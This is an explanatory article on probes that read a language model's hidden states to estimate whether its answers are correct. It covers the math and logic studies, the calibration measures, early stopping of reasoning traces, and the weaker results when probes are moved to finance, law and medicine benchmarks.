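# Hidden-state correctness probes and open-ended reasoning

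## How does a probe estimate whether an answer in mathematics is correct?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while working on a problem to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. Researchers have developed these probes mainly on mathematics and logic, where every problem has a known answer, so they can train the probe on answers labeled right or wrong. It is an open question whether probes can also work on essays, legal arguments and advice, where many different answers would be acceptable and there is no answer key. This section starts with mathematics because the method relies on the answer key at several points.

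### Hidden states, probes and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025, *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*). The model computes each state from all the text up to that point, so the state at the last token of a solution can carry information about the whole solution.

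A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model stays frozen. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, usually with the sigmoid function. Suppose a hidden state had just three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the probe had weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.2. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.62, so the probe estimates a 62% chance that the answer is right. A real probe of this kind does the same calculation with thousands of weights.

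Training sets the probe's weights using the model's answers to example problems, each labeled 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For example, an answer to "17 × 23" is labeled 1 if it is 391 and 0 if it is 381. Training adjusts the weights until right answers tend to get high scores and wrong answers low ones.

The labels determine what a probe's score means. If they record only whether the final answer was right, the score estimates only that. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that such labels give a probe no direct supervision on where or how a solution went wrong. They also count a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through a mistake. Piotrowski and colleagues accept this in their own labels and consider such cases rare, which is probably fair for school mathematics.

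### AUROC, calibration and ECE

A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

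A probe is well calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by score, measures the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages those gaps. For example, suppose two bins hold equal numbers of answers. If one has an average score of 0.90 and 84% right answers, and the other has an average score of 0.40 and 50% right answers, the gaps are 0.06 and 0.10 and the ECE is 0.08.

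A probe can have a good AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. Halving every score from a well-calibrated probe keeps the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, the same, but makes the probe poorly calibrated. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a probe that ignores the hidden states and always outputs 0.70 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found information about correctness in the hidden states. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

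### Two forerunners

The idea predates today's reasoning models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an extra output to language models at Anthropic and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the extra output of their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86. But they retrained the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe on a frozen model.

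Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model frozen. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded the hidden states as a model read them. They then trained a small network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, on test sentences of which half were true. One of the models, when asked directly with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than chance.

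### From reasoning trace to training example

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long reasoning trace before it gives a final answer. The trace often continues after the model has reached that answer. NYU Shanghai's *Reasoning Models Know When They’re Right*, a plain-language account of the research described below, opens with DeepSeek R1 being asked what 1 + 1 equals. The model gets 2 almost at once, then considers binary, where the sum is written as 10, then Boolean algebra, where it might be 1, and keeps going.

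Each such stopping point is an intermediate answer, meaning an answer to the whole problem given partway through the trace. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the hidden states at those points contain information about the intermediate answer's correctness. The question of whether such probes extend to open-ended reasoning starts mostly from this study.

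The researchers first collected traces from six open models. Five belong to the R1-Distill series, which DeepSeek made by training existing models on text generated by its larger R1. These are Llama versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The problems came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder American contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). For AIME, the researchers used problems from 1983 to 2024 for training and those from 2025 for testing. They took at most 1,000 training problems from each dataset.

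Next they split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and searched each paragraph for words and phrases that tend to mark a new attempt: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". They then grouped paragraphs from the same attempt into one chunk.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, then produced the labels. Its prompt contained the chunks of a trace and the true answer. For each chunk, Gemini indicated whether the text arrived at a result, copied out that result, and marked it correct or incorrect by comparing it with the true answer. Zhang and colleagues merged any chunk without a result into the nearest one that had a result. Gemini therefore had the true answer both when it found the intermediate answers and when it graded them. Having the true answer makes grading easy. Finding the intermediate answers depends on it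 less obviously, but Gemini might have picked out different places if the prompt had not included it.

The researchers recorded one hidden state for each finished chunk, taken from the last layer at the last token. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 1,000 GSM8K problems gave 7,379 training examples, or about seven intermediate answers per problem.

The probe itself is a network of two layers. Writing $e_i$ for the hidden state of chunk $i$ and $p_i$ for the estimated probability that its answer is right,

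$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the numbers that training adjusts, ReLU replaces negative values by zero, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training looks for the values that make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w\,\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big)$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 or 0, so only one of the two terms counts for any given example. An example adds more to the sum the further its score is from its label. For instance, a wrong answer adds −log 0.1, about 2.3, if its score is 0.9, but only about 0.1 if its score is 0.1.

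The factor $w$ is included because strong models are mostly right, so a probe could do well by calling every answer correct. It equals the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, which gives the two groups equal total weight. Used alone, $w$ would also harm calibration, since the probe would learn scores suited to data in which half of all answers are wrong. The second factor, $\alpha$, scales the correction up or down, and Zhang and colleagues tried eight values of it. For the 8-billion Llama model on GSM8K, where 71% of the training answers were right, $w$ is about 0.41 and they selected $\alpha$ = 3, so the product is about 1.2, which is close to no reweighting.

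The search also covered the width of the middle layer. The authors held back a fifth of the training data, ranked the candidate probes by their accuracy on it, and kept the one with the fewest parameters from the top ten. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the selected probe had no middle layer and was just a weighted sum, as in the three-number example above. Unlike a large classifier, which might itself compute whether an answer is right, a weighted sum can do very little computation, so most of what it uses must already be present in the hidden state in a simple form.

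### Results within each dataset

Zhang and colleagues first tested each probe on new problems from the same dataset as its training examples. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, along with the range across all six models for the two measures they tabulate in full.

| Dataset | AUROC, 8B Llama | ECE, 8B Llama | ECE, all six models | Brier, 8B Llama | Brier, all six models |
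|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.17 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10–0.18 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.23 |

The probe performs well on the two large mathematics sets. An AUROC of 0.84 means that, using a single hidden state, the probe scores a right answer higher than a wrong one about five times in six. Larger models generally gave better probes, and the probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 on AIME.

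Zhang and colleagues summarize their findings as AUROC above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1 for all probes, but their tables contain exceptions. AUROC is 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic. ECE is 0.10 or more in six of the 24 combinations and reaches 0.14 for the smallest Qwen model on AIME.

On KnowLogic, the probe's ECE of 0.07 makes it seem better than it is. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got somewhat under half of the answers right, so giving every answer that share as its score would produce a Brier score of about 0.25. The probe's 0.23 is only slightly better. The authors' explanation, a reasonable guess, is that the models' own training data contained more mathematics than logic.

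The AIME results are shaky for a different reason, the small number of problems. The 2025 contest has 30, and discarding traces that ran too long left some models with as few as 25. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC above 0.9 comes from 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper reports that the probe was 85% accurate, that 37% of the answers it accepted were right, and that it accepted 38% of the right answers. These figures imply that about 12% of the test answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been about 88% accurate, which is better than the probe's yes-or-no judgments. The probe still ranks the answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.80.

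The reverse happened with QwQ-32B on GSM8K, where the probe had an excellent ECE of 0.03 but passed nearly every answer, right or wrong, when its scores were turned into verdicts. The model was right so often that a probe could be well calibrated while catching hardly any errors.

All these figures come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset; the probes performed less consistently across datasets. The figures also don't separate the information in the hidden states from simpler signs of error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that solutions are wrong more often when they are long or when the model writes them with low confidence.

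### Before the answer appears

Hidden states earlier in a chunk, as well as the one at its end, might contain information about correctness. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, recorded the hidden state at the end of every paragraph, and labeled each paragraph by whether the next intermediate answer was correct. A probe trained on these examples has to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written it.

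The probe's accuracy rose from 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk to 69% halfway through, 74% at the 95% mark, and a peak of 79% at the end. Most of the gain came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

Accuracy of 65% at the one-tenth mark is not very impressive on its own. The paper's other figures for this model imply that roughly 70% of its intermediate answers on the MATH test were right, so calling every answer right would score about as well or better. The stronger evidence is that the AUROC, which no constant guess can raise above 0.5, also rises as the answer approaches. Piotrowski and colleagues found that their classifiers beat chance even on the first few tokens of a solution, most visibly on MATH. The model has hardly calculated anything at that point, and a likely explanation is that the hidden states reflect how hard the problem is.

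### Models without long reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes one short solution. On MATH, this probe did much worse than the probe for the reasoning version of the same model, with lower classification scores and a larger calibration error. This held even when they tested the reasoning model's probe only on final answers to make the comparison fairer. They think training on long reasoning traces strengthens the information about correctness.

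Training for long reasoning may help, but a second study from the same month suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. LiLaVe, a verifier built by Piotrowski and colleagues, reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on a 500-problem MATH test with Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such training. LiLaVe uses 80 hidden states per answer, from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens. It scores each state separately with a set of decision trees and averages the scores. Its training data cover 1,000 problems per dataset, with answers sampled at five levels of randomness, so the same problem often has both right and wrong answers. The chat model's probe had only one answer per problem and one hidden state per answer, which could explain a good part of its weakness.

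Across five mathematics tests, LiLaVe's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. Asking the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10 gave 0.60 to 0.79, and using the probabilities the model assigned to its last tokens gave 0.63 to 0.81. Two full-sized language models, each trained as a verifier on more than 250,000 examples, scored between 0.73 and 0.90. LiLaVe was trained on about 5,000 examples per dataset and takes very little compute to run.

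### Stopping a trace early

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use the probe for early exit, which means stopping a reasoning trace once the probe's score passes a threshold. In an invented example, a model works on a problem whose answer is 42, and its trace contains four intermediate answers, one after every 600 tokens.

| Intermediate answer | Tokens so far | Probe's score | Action at threshold 0.85 |
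|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 600 | 0.31 | continue |
| 42 | 1,200 | 0.74 | continue |
| 42 | 1,800 | 0.91 | stop, answer 42 |
| 42 | 2,400 | 0.95 | (not reached) |

The rule saves 600 of 2,400 tokens, a quarter. A threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the model at the second answer and saved half. But if the probe had given the incorrect answer of 36 a score of 0.88, the rule would have stopped the model before it could correct the mistake. A lower threshold saves more tokens but makes such errors more likely.

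The experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. With a probe threshold of 0.85, it got 88.2% right, a difference of two problems on a test of about 500, and used about 24% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, it still got 88.6% right and used 19% fewer tokens. A cruder rule stopped the model after a fixed number of intermediate answers, regardless of what they were. At similar token use, this rule got roughly 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8. The probe's scores therefore carry information about when to stop, beyond the fact that most traces are too long.

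Two features of the set-up make the result look slightly better than it is. First, the evaluation applied the rule to traces that were already complete, looking for the first intermediate answer that passed. Second, the paper reports results for a range of thresholds but doesn't describe a separate set of problems for choosing one. Someone using the method has to choose the threshold beforehand.

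Later work tries to address this second weakness. *LYNX* (2025) trains a probe on mathematics problems to act at cue words in the trace, then sets its threshold on a held-out set with a conformal method, a statistical procedure that aims to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists several such methods that use hidden states, only some of which come with this kind of error guarantee. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a larger saving on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using 68% fewer tokens while keeping 97% of the original performance, but its probe predicts which of the listed options is the answer, so it needs a list of options.

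### Where the known answers come in

The finished probe needs no answer key to produce a score. Everything that leads up to the score, and everything that tells anyone whether to trust it, does need one. In the work of Zhang and colleagues known answers enter at these points:

1. They chose mathematics and logic because a program can check the answers.
2. Within KnowLogic they kept only the questions with a single correct answer, so that Gemini could extract intermediate answers reliably.
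3. Gemini had the true answer in its prompt while it looked for the intermediate answers, and so the key may have influenced which stretches of text became examples at all.
4. Gemini compared each intermediate answer with the true one, and that comparison is the label.
5. The weight $w$ comes from the counts of right and wrong answers, and the choice among candidate probes came from their accuracy on labelled examples.
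6. Only a comparison with the true answers showed that a threshold of 0.9 cost no accuracy on MATH and that 0.85 cost a little. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the best threshold for deciding when a model should revise its answer ran from 0.41 to 0.81 over four mathematics datasets, which means that a new kind of problem needs new labelled examples just to set this one number.
7. AUROC, ECE, the Brier score and the accuracy after early exit all count right and wrong answers, and without a key none of them has a value.

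## Does such a probe work in other subjects where answers can still be checked?

A probe trained on school mathematics may have learned about correctness in general, or only about school mathematics. The simplest way to find out is to run it on a different kind of problem that also has known answers. This is an easier test than essays or legal advice because researchers can still count the probe's mistakes. So far, probes have carried over well between similar mathematics datasets. On less similar problems, they often keep some ability to rank answers, but their scores tend to stop matching the share of answers that are right.

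### Between mathematics and logic

Zhang and colleagues ran the probes trained on one dataset, unchanged, on the test problems of the other datasets. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with AUROC first and ECE in parentheses.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
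| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The numbers are best compared within a column, because some datasets are harder to rank than others for any probe. The GSM8K and MATH probes are almost interchangeable on each other's problems. On KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles, even the probe trained on that dataset reaches only 0.67, and the GSM8K probe reaches 0.56, not far above chance. The GSM8K probe can hardly rank the answers there, so its respectable-looking ECE of 0.10 means little.

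Transfer from logic to mathematics works better. The KnowLogic probe ranks mathematics answers with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, higher than on its own logic puzzles. Something in the hidden states therefore correlates with correctness in both kinds of problem, though it need not be correctness itself. The 0.81 on AIME is weak evidence because only about 40 of the intermediate answers in that small test are correct.

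The same experiment on the other five models gives a wider spread. Mathematics probes score between 0.60 and 0.76 on KnowLogic, and KnowLogic probes score between 0.61 and 0.91 on mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model does especially well, with 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.89 on MATH for the probe trained on puzzles. (The paper's tables for these five models all list the same scores for probes tested on their own dataset, apparently by a copying error, so only the transfer scores are usable.)

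Transfer can also fail within mathematics. With QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH has an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K, which is supposed to be the easier dataset. This is one bad result out of many, and it could be a quirk of that model, which makes few errors on GSM8K. Still, anyone who wants to use a probe on new problems has to test it on them first, even if they look similar to the old ones.

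### How ranking survives when calibration fails

The KnowLogic probe's ECE rises from 0.07 on its own puzzles to between 0.17 and 0.31 on mathematics. The MATH probe's ECE rises from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME, though its AUROC there is still 0.76. A probe can lose its calibration and still rank answers usefully because calibration also depends on how often answers are right, which varies a lot between datasets. About 77% of the Llama model's intermediate answers are right in the MATH training data, compared with 44% in the KnowLogic training data and roughly 12% in the AIME test.

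Suppose that right answers look the same to the probe in both datasets, that wrong answers do too, and that only the mix changes. If $b$ is the share of right answers in the training data and $b'$ the share in the new data, then an answer with a well-calibrated score of $p$ in the old data has a probability $p'$ of being right in the new data, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

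For example, a probe might be trained where 70% of answers are right and used where 12% are. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in the old data. The overall odds of a right answer fall from 2.33 to 0.136, a factor of about 0.058, so the new odds for this answer are about 0.53 to 1, or a 34% chance of being right. This correction lowers every score but keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

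This matters for early exit, which relies on a fixed threshold. On MATH, stopping at a score of 0.90 did not reduce the Llama model's accuracy. In the example, the same threshold would accept answers that are probably wrong. The opposite shift wastes tokens. If a probe is trained on data where 44% of answers are right and runs on data where 70% are, a score of 0.70 corresponds to an 87% chance of being right, but a threshold of 0.85 would still make the model continue.

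The change in mix can't fully explain these results. A change in mix alone would leave every AUROC the same, but the mathematics probes clearly rank KnowLogic answers worse than the KnowLogic probe does. ECE also doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low. If only the mix has changed, a modest number of labeled answers from the new subject is enough to correct the scores. But rescaling can't fix the GSM8K probe's poor ranking of KnowLogic answers.

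### Does each task have its own probe?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on separate tasks to distinguish the activations behind right answers from those behind wrong ones. The probes failed to transfer between tasks. A linear probe scores a hidden state with a weighted sum, and its weights define the direction in which moving the hidden state raises the score fastest. If models represented correctness in one general way, probes trained on different tasks should have similar directions, but these had little in common.

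Two sets of weights $w$ and $v$ are orthogonal when their cosine similarity is zero:

$$\cos(w,v) = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = 0$$

The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, since 1 − 1 = 0, even though both classifiers use both numbers. Azizian and colleagues also report a more extreme separation, in classifiers trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so that each relies on only the few numbers most useful for its task. Classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different numbers, as classifiers with weights (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, −1) would.

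The failure to transfer is stronger evidence against a general signal than the comparison of weights, because two classifiers can have orthogonal weights and still give every answer the same score. For example, if two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, one classifier could put all its weight on the first and another could put all its weight on the second. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, many of them correlated, and a penalty on nonzero weights makes the choice among correlated numbers rather arbitrary.

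Azizian and colleagues tried training on several tasks at once, using more elaborate classifiers that included mixtures of probes and tasks, but these didn't overcome the problem. They think this is probably because activations from different tasks form clearly separate clusters. If so, a classifier that has learned to separate correct from incorrect answers in one cluster has no information about how to separate them in another. When Zhang and colleagues plotted their hidden states in two dimensions, logic puzzles and mathematics also fell in different areas.

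Azizian and colleagues' phrase "intrinsically task-dependent" still overstates the results on mathematics and logic. The GSM8K and MATH probes transfer to each other's datasets in most models, and the KnowLogic probe keeps much of its ranking ability on mathematics. Both sets of results fit an older study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024), which found that probes for errors generally failed to carry over to other datasets but did better where the two datasets called for similar skills. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado et al., 2025) found a similar boundary with probes applied after the model reads the question but before it writes anything. These probes carried over between datasets of factual knowledge but failed on mathematics. Whether a probe works in a new subject may therefore depend on how closely that subject resembles the training problems, and nobody has a good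 measure of that for essays or advice.

### A test in medicine, law and finance

Logic puzzles are still close to mathematics in many ways. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RMCB that covers many more subjects. It contains 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models, ranging from the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning to QwQ-32B.

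The training data consist of 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. These include GSM8K for mathematics, TAT-QA for finance, MedQA for medicine and LEXam for law, and the other six cover science, common sense and logic. The test data come from six different datasets with about 52,000 questions in total. The researchers chose the settings for each method using only held-out questions from the training datasets. The test datasets are therefore new to every method, but the training data include examples from each broad subject. This makes transfer easier than it would be if the methods were trained on mathematics and tested on law.

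All the questions have reference answers. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the model's choice with the correct letter. For free-form questions, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was given the question and judged whether the answer was equivalent to the reference answer. GPT-5-nano also labeled the intermediate answers. The automatic labeling cost about $746 in total, which shows that labels are cheap when reference answers exist.

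The benchmark is less open-ended than its subject names suggest. The legal test consists of 15 tasks from LegalBench, and 9,306 of its 21,167 questions are yes-or-no questions about international citizenship law. Other tasks involve deciding whether a contract clause grants a license, or whether someone's online post is about a housing problem. None of the 15 tasks requires a legal argument. LEXam includes open questions from real law exams, which the model answers at length and the grader compares with a reference answer, but these appear only in the training data.

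Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared more than ten methods. The table shows some of them, with results averaged first over the six test datasets and then over the six models.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Zhang and colleagues | hidden state of a single chunk | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | the model's own rating of its answer | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| TLCC-CONV | token probabilities, summarized for each chunk | 0.639 | 0.178 |
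| SFHS-Conv | hidden states of all chunks, in order | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | hidden states of all chunks, linked in a chain | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| ETTIN | text of the question and the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | the same text, divided into chunks | 0.670 | 0.148 |

These results are weak. Even at the best AUROC, 0.672, a right answer outscores a wrong one only about two times in three, and even at the best ECE, 0.148, scores are off by about 15 percentage points. Methods that use all the chunks clearly beat the original probe, but the more complicated ways of combining the chunks add little. The authors suspect that the amount of information in the chunks' hidden states limits performance.

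ETTIN, a small network with about 17 million parameters, got the best AUROC using only the text of the reasoning model's input and output, without access to its hidden states. Its lead of 0.013 over the best hidden-state method is smaller than the variation between models, so this isn't good evidence that text works better than hidden states. But on this benchmark, access to the hidden states gave no visible advantage over reading the trace.

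### Results by subject

The results differ greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. This table gives the results for Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the six models, and the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Test dataset | Subject | Model's accuracy | AUROC, probe of Zhang and colleagues | AUROC, GraphSAGE | AUROC, ETTIN | ECE, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 92% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
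| BBH | mixed reasoning puzzles | 74% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in 14 fields | 54% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| FinQA | company accounts | 26% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| LegalBench | law | 47% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| MedMCQA | medicine | 23% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The hidden-state methods do about as well on the puzzles in BBH and the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, which range from physics to law and history, as they do on mathematics. They do much worse on the finance and law benchmarks, FinQA and LegalBench. The pattern is similar for Qwen3-8B, with GraphSAGE scoring 0.68 on MATH and 0.76 on BBH but only 0.62 on FinQA and 0.61 on LegalBench. So the methods find some signal outside mathematics, though it is modest in finance and law.

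The probe's weak results in finance may be partly due to wrong labels. GPT-5-nano was prompted to judge whether each result "exactly matches" the reference answer, and if it applied this strictly, it could have marked correct figures wrong for being rounded differently. Phi-4-mini got 50% right on the financial training set and 26% on FinQA. FinQA may be harder, but such labeling errors would also lower both Phi-4-mini's measured accuracy and the probe's AUROC.

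The medical result is probably not real. MedMCQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and all six models got between 23% and 29% right. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, four of the same models got between 67% and 83% right. It is hard to see how a model could do so well on one medical exam and no better than guessing on another. The paper describes MedMCQA as exceptionally challenging, and its plots show that the share of right answers there hardly changes as the scores rise. The same pattern would appear if the answer key had nothing to do with the questions.

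The models' answers may have been graded against placeholders instead of real answers. The creators of MedMCQA don't publish the answers to its test questions, so a public copy of the test set might have had placeholders where the answers should be. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used what they call the full test set, with 6,150 questions, and the dataset catalog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also lists a test split of that size. This explanation isn't certain, because the creators' own description gives 6,150 as the size of the validation set. But every model scored close to what guessing would give, which is reason enough to disregard the medical figures.

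Excluding MedMCQA raises the averages slightly. If ETTIN's AUROC on MedMCQA is 0.50 for every model, as it should be with meaningless labels, its average rises from 0.672 over all six datasets to about 0.71 over the other five. The same correction raises the average for the probe of Zhang and colleagues from 0.598 to about 0.62. Both averages are still well below the original study's figures for mathematics.

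The length limit is another problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cut off every trace at 4,096 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed 30,000 in their main experiments and discarded traces that ran over. A reasoning model can easily use more than 4,096 tokens on a hard problem. If it is cut off before it states an answer, the grader has nothing to match with the reference and will presumably mark the trace wrong, even though the model might have reached the right answer with more tokens.

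This may have badly affected Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. It got 72% of the MedQA questions right but only 14% on GSM8K and 4% on MATH, and 73% of its chunks on MATH contained no result. The researchers had also set a strong penalty on repeated tokens for this model to prevent loops. Mathematics requires repeating symbols, so the penalty could have done as much damage as the length limit. Whatever the cause, the model's mathematics labels seem to reflect whether it produced an answer more than whether its reasoning was sound, and they count as much in the averages as any other model's.

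### Why the studies disagree

Mislabeled questions and truncated traces make the probe results in RMCB look worse than they should, but they can't fully explain the low scores. Zhang and colleagues' probe, trained on GSM8K, had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RMCB's version of the probe, which also had GSM8K in its training data, scored 0.63 on MATH with Phi-4-mini and 0.68 with Qwen3-8B. Both models got more than 90% of the MATH questions right, so truncation can't have produced many false labels there.

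One difference is that Zhang and colleagues scored every intermediate answer, including early attempts that the model later corrected, while RMCB gives each trace one score for its final answer. Some of the pairs behind Zhang and colleagues' AUROC therefore compare a failed first attempt with a successful later one, and the two may be easy to tell apart because the model is already uncertain in the first. By the final answer, the model has usually settled on something, right or wrong. Piotrowski and colleagues' results on MATH show that a probe can still rank final answers, but their probe was also trained on MATH and used many more hidden states per answer.

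The mix of training data may also matter. Only a tenth of the RMCB training questions are from GSM8K, and training on the rest could make the probe less suited to mathematics. If Azizian and colleagues are right that different tasks need different directions, a single probe for ten datasets can't suit each one as well as a separate probe could. This would also explain why a mixed training set didn't produce good results in law and finance, even though it included examples from both.

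*CLUE* (2026) reports better results beyond mathematics, on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on WebInstruct-verified, which covers a wide range of subjects with checkable answers. The method measures how the hidden state changes from the start of a reasoning trace to the end, then checks whether this change is closer to the average for past traces that succeeded or for those that failed. It is mainly used to choose among many answers a model has written to the same question, and much of its success is that the chosen answer is correct more often.

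Choosing between answers to the same question is a different task from the one in RMCB, where each question has only one answer and the AUROC compares answers to different questions. A probe that gives 0.9 to every answer on easy questions and 0.3 to every answer on hard ones will have a good AUROC across questions, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Another probe might reliably pick the best of 64 answers to each question but have a poor overall AUROC because its scores shift too much from one question to the next.

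The results for Phi-4-mini suggest that a good deal of the probe's performance comes from detecting how difficult the question is. One of the methods in RMCB reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before any reasoning, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. On MMLU-Pro its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the probe of Zhang and colleagues, which had access to the reasoning.

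## Does the probe read correctness, or signs that go along with it?

The method that predicted errors on MMLU-Pro did so from the question alone, before the model had written an answer to check. It must have relied on something that goes along with correctness, most likely how hard the question was.

In mathematics, many signs go along with correctness. Wrong solutions are often longer than right ones and come more often from hard problems. Some break off without a proper final answer, and in others the model never settles on one. Training only adjusts a probe to match its labels, so the probe will use any of these signs that help. This hardly matters for early exit on mathematics problems, where a sign that reliably accompanies correct answers is almost as useful as correctness itself, but it matters a great deal for essays. Length doesn't make an essay worse, an essay on a hard question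 can be excellent, and a writer who never hesitates may have ignored the objections. A probe that had learned these signs would still give every essay a score between 0 and 1, but the scores might only rank the essays by length or hesitation.

One way to check is to compare the probe with a surface baseline, a predictor that uses only visible features of the text, such as length and format. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's AUROC is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything a reader couldn't see.

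### What the text already gives away

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. Two large language models judged the conclusions and agreed on at least 99% of them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a baseline using ten visible features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness, predicted these judgments with an AUROC of 0.947, while probes on the hidden states reached 0.818. Under a more lenient standard of correctness, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837, and combining the two kinds of information didn't help. The baseline did better because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot.

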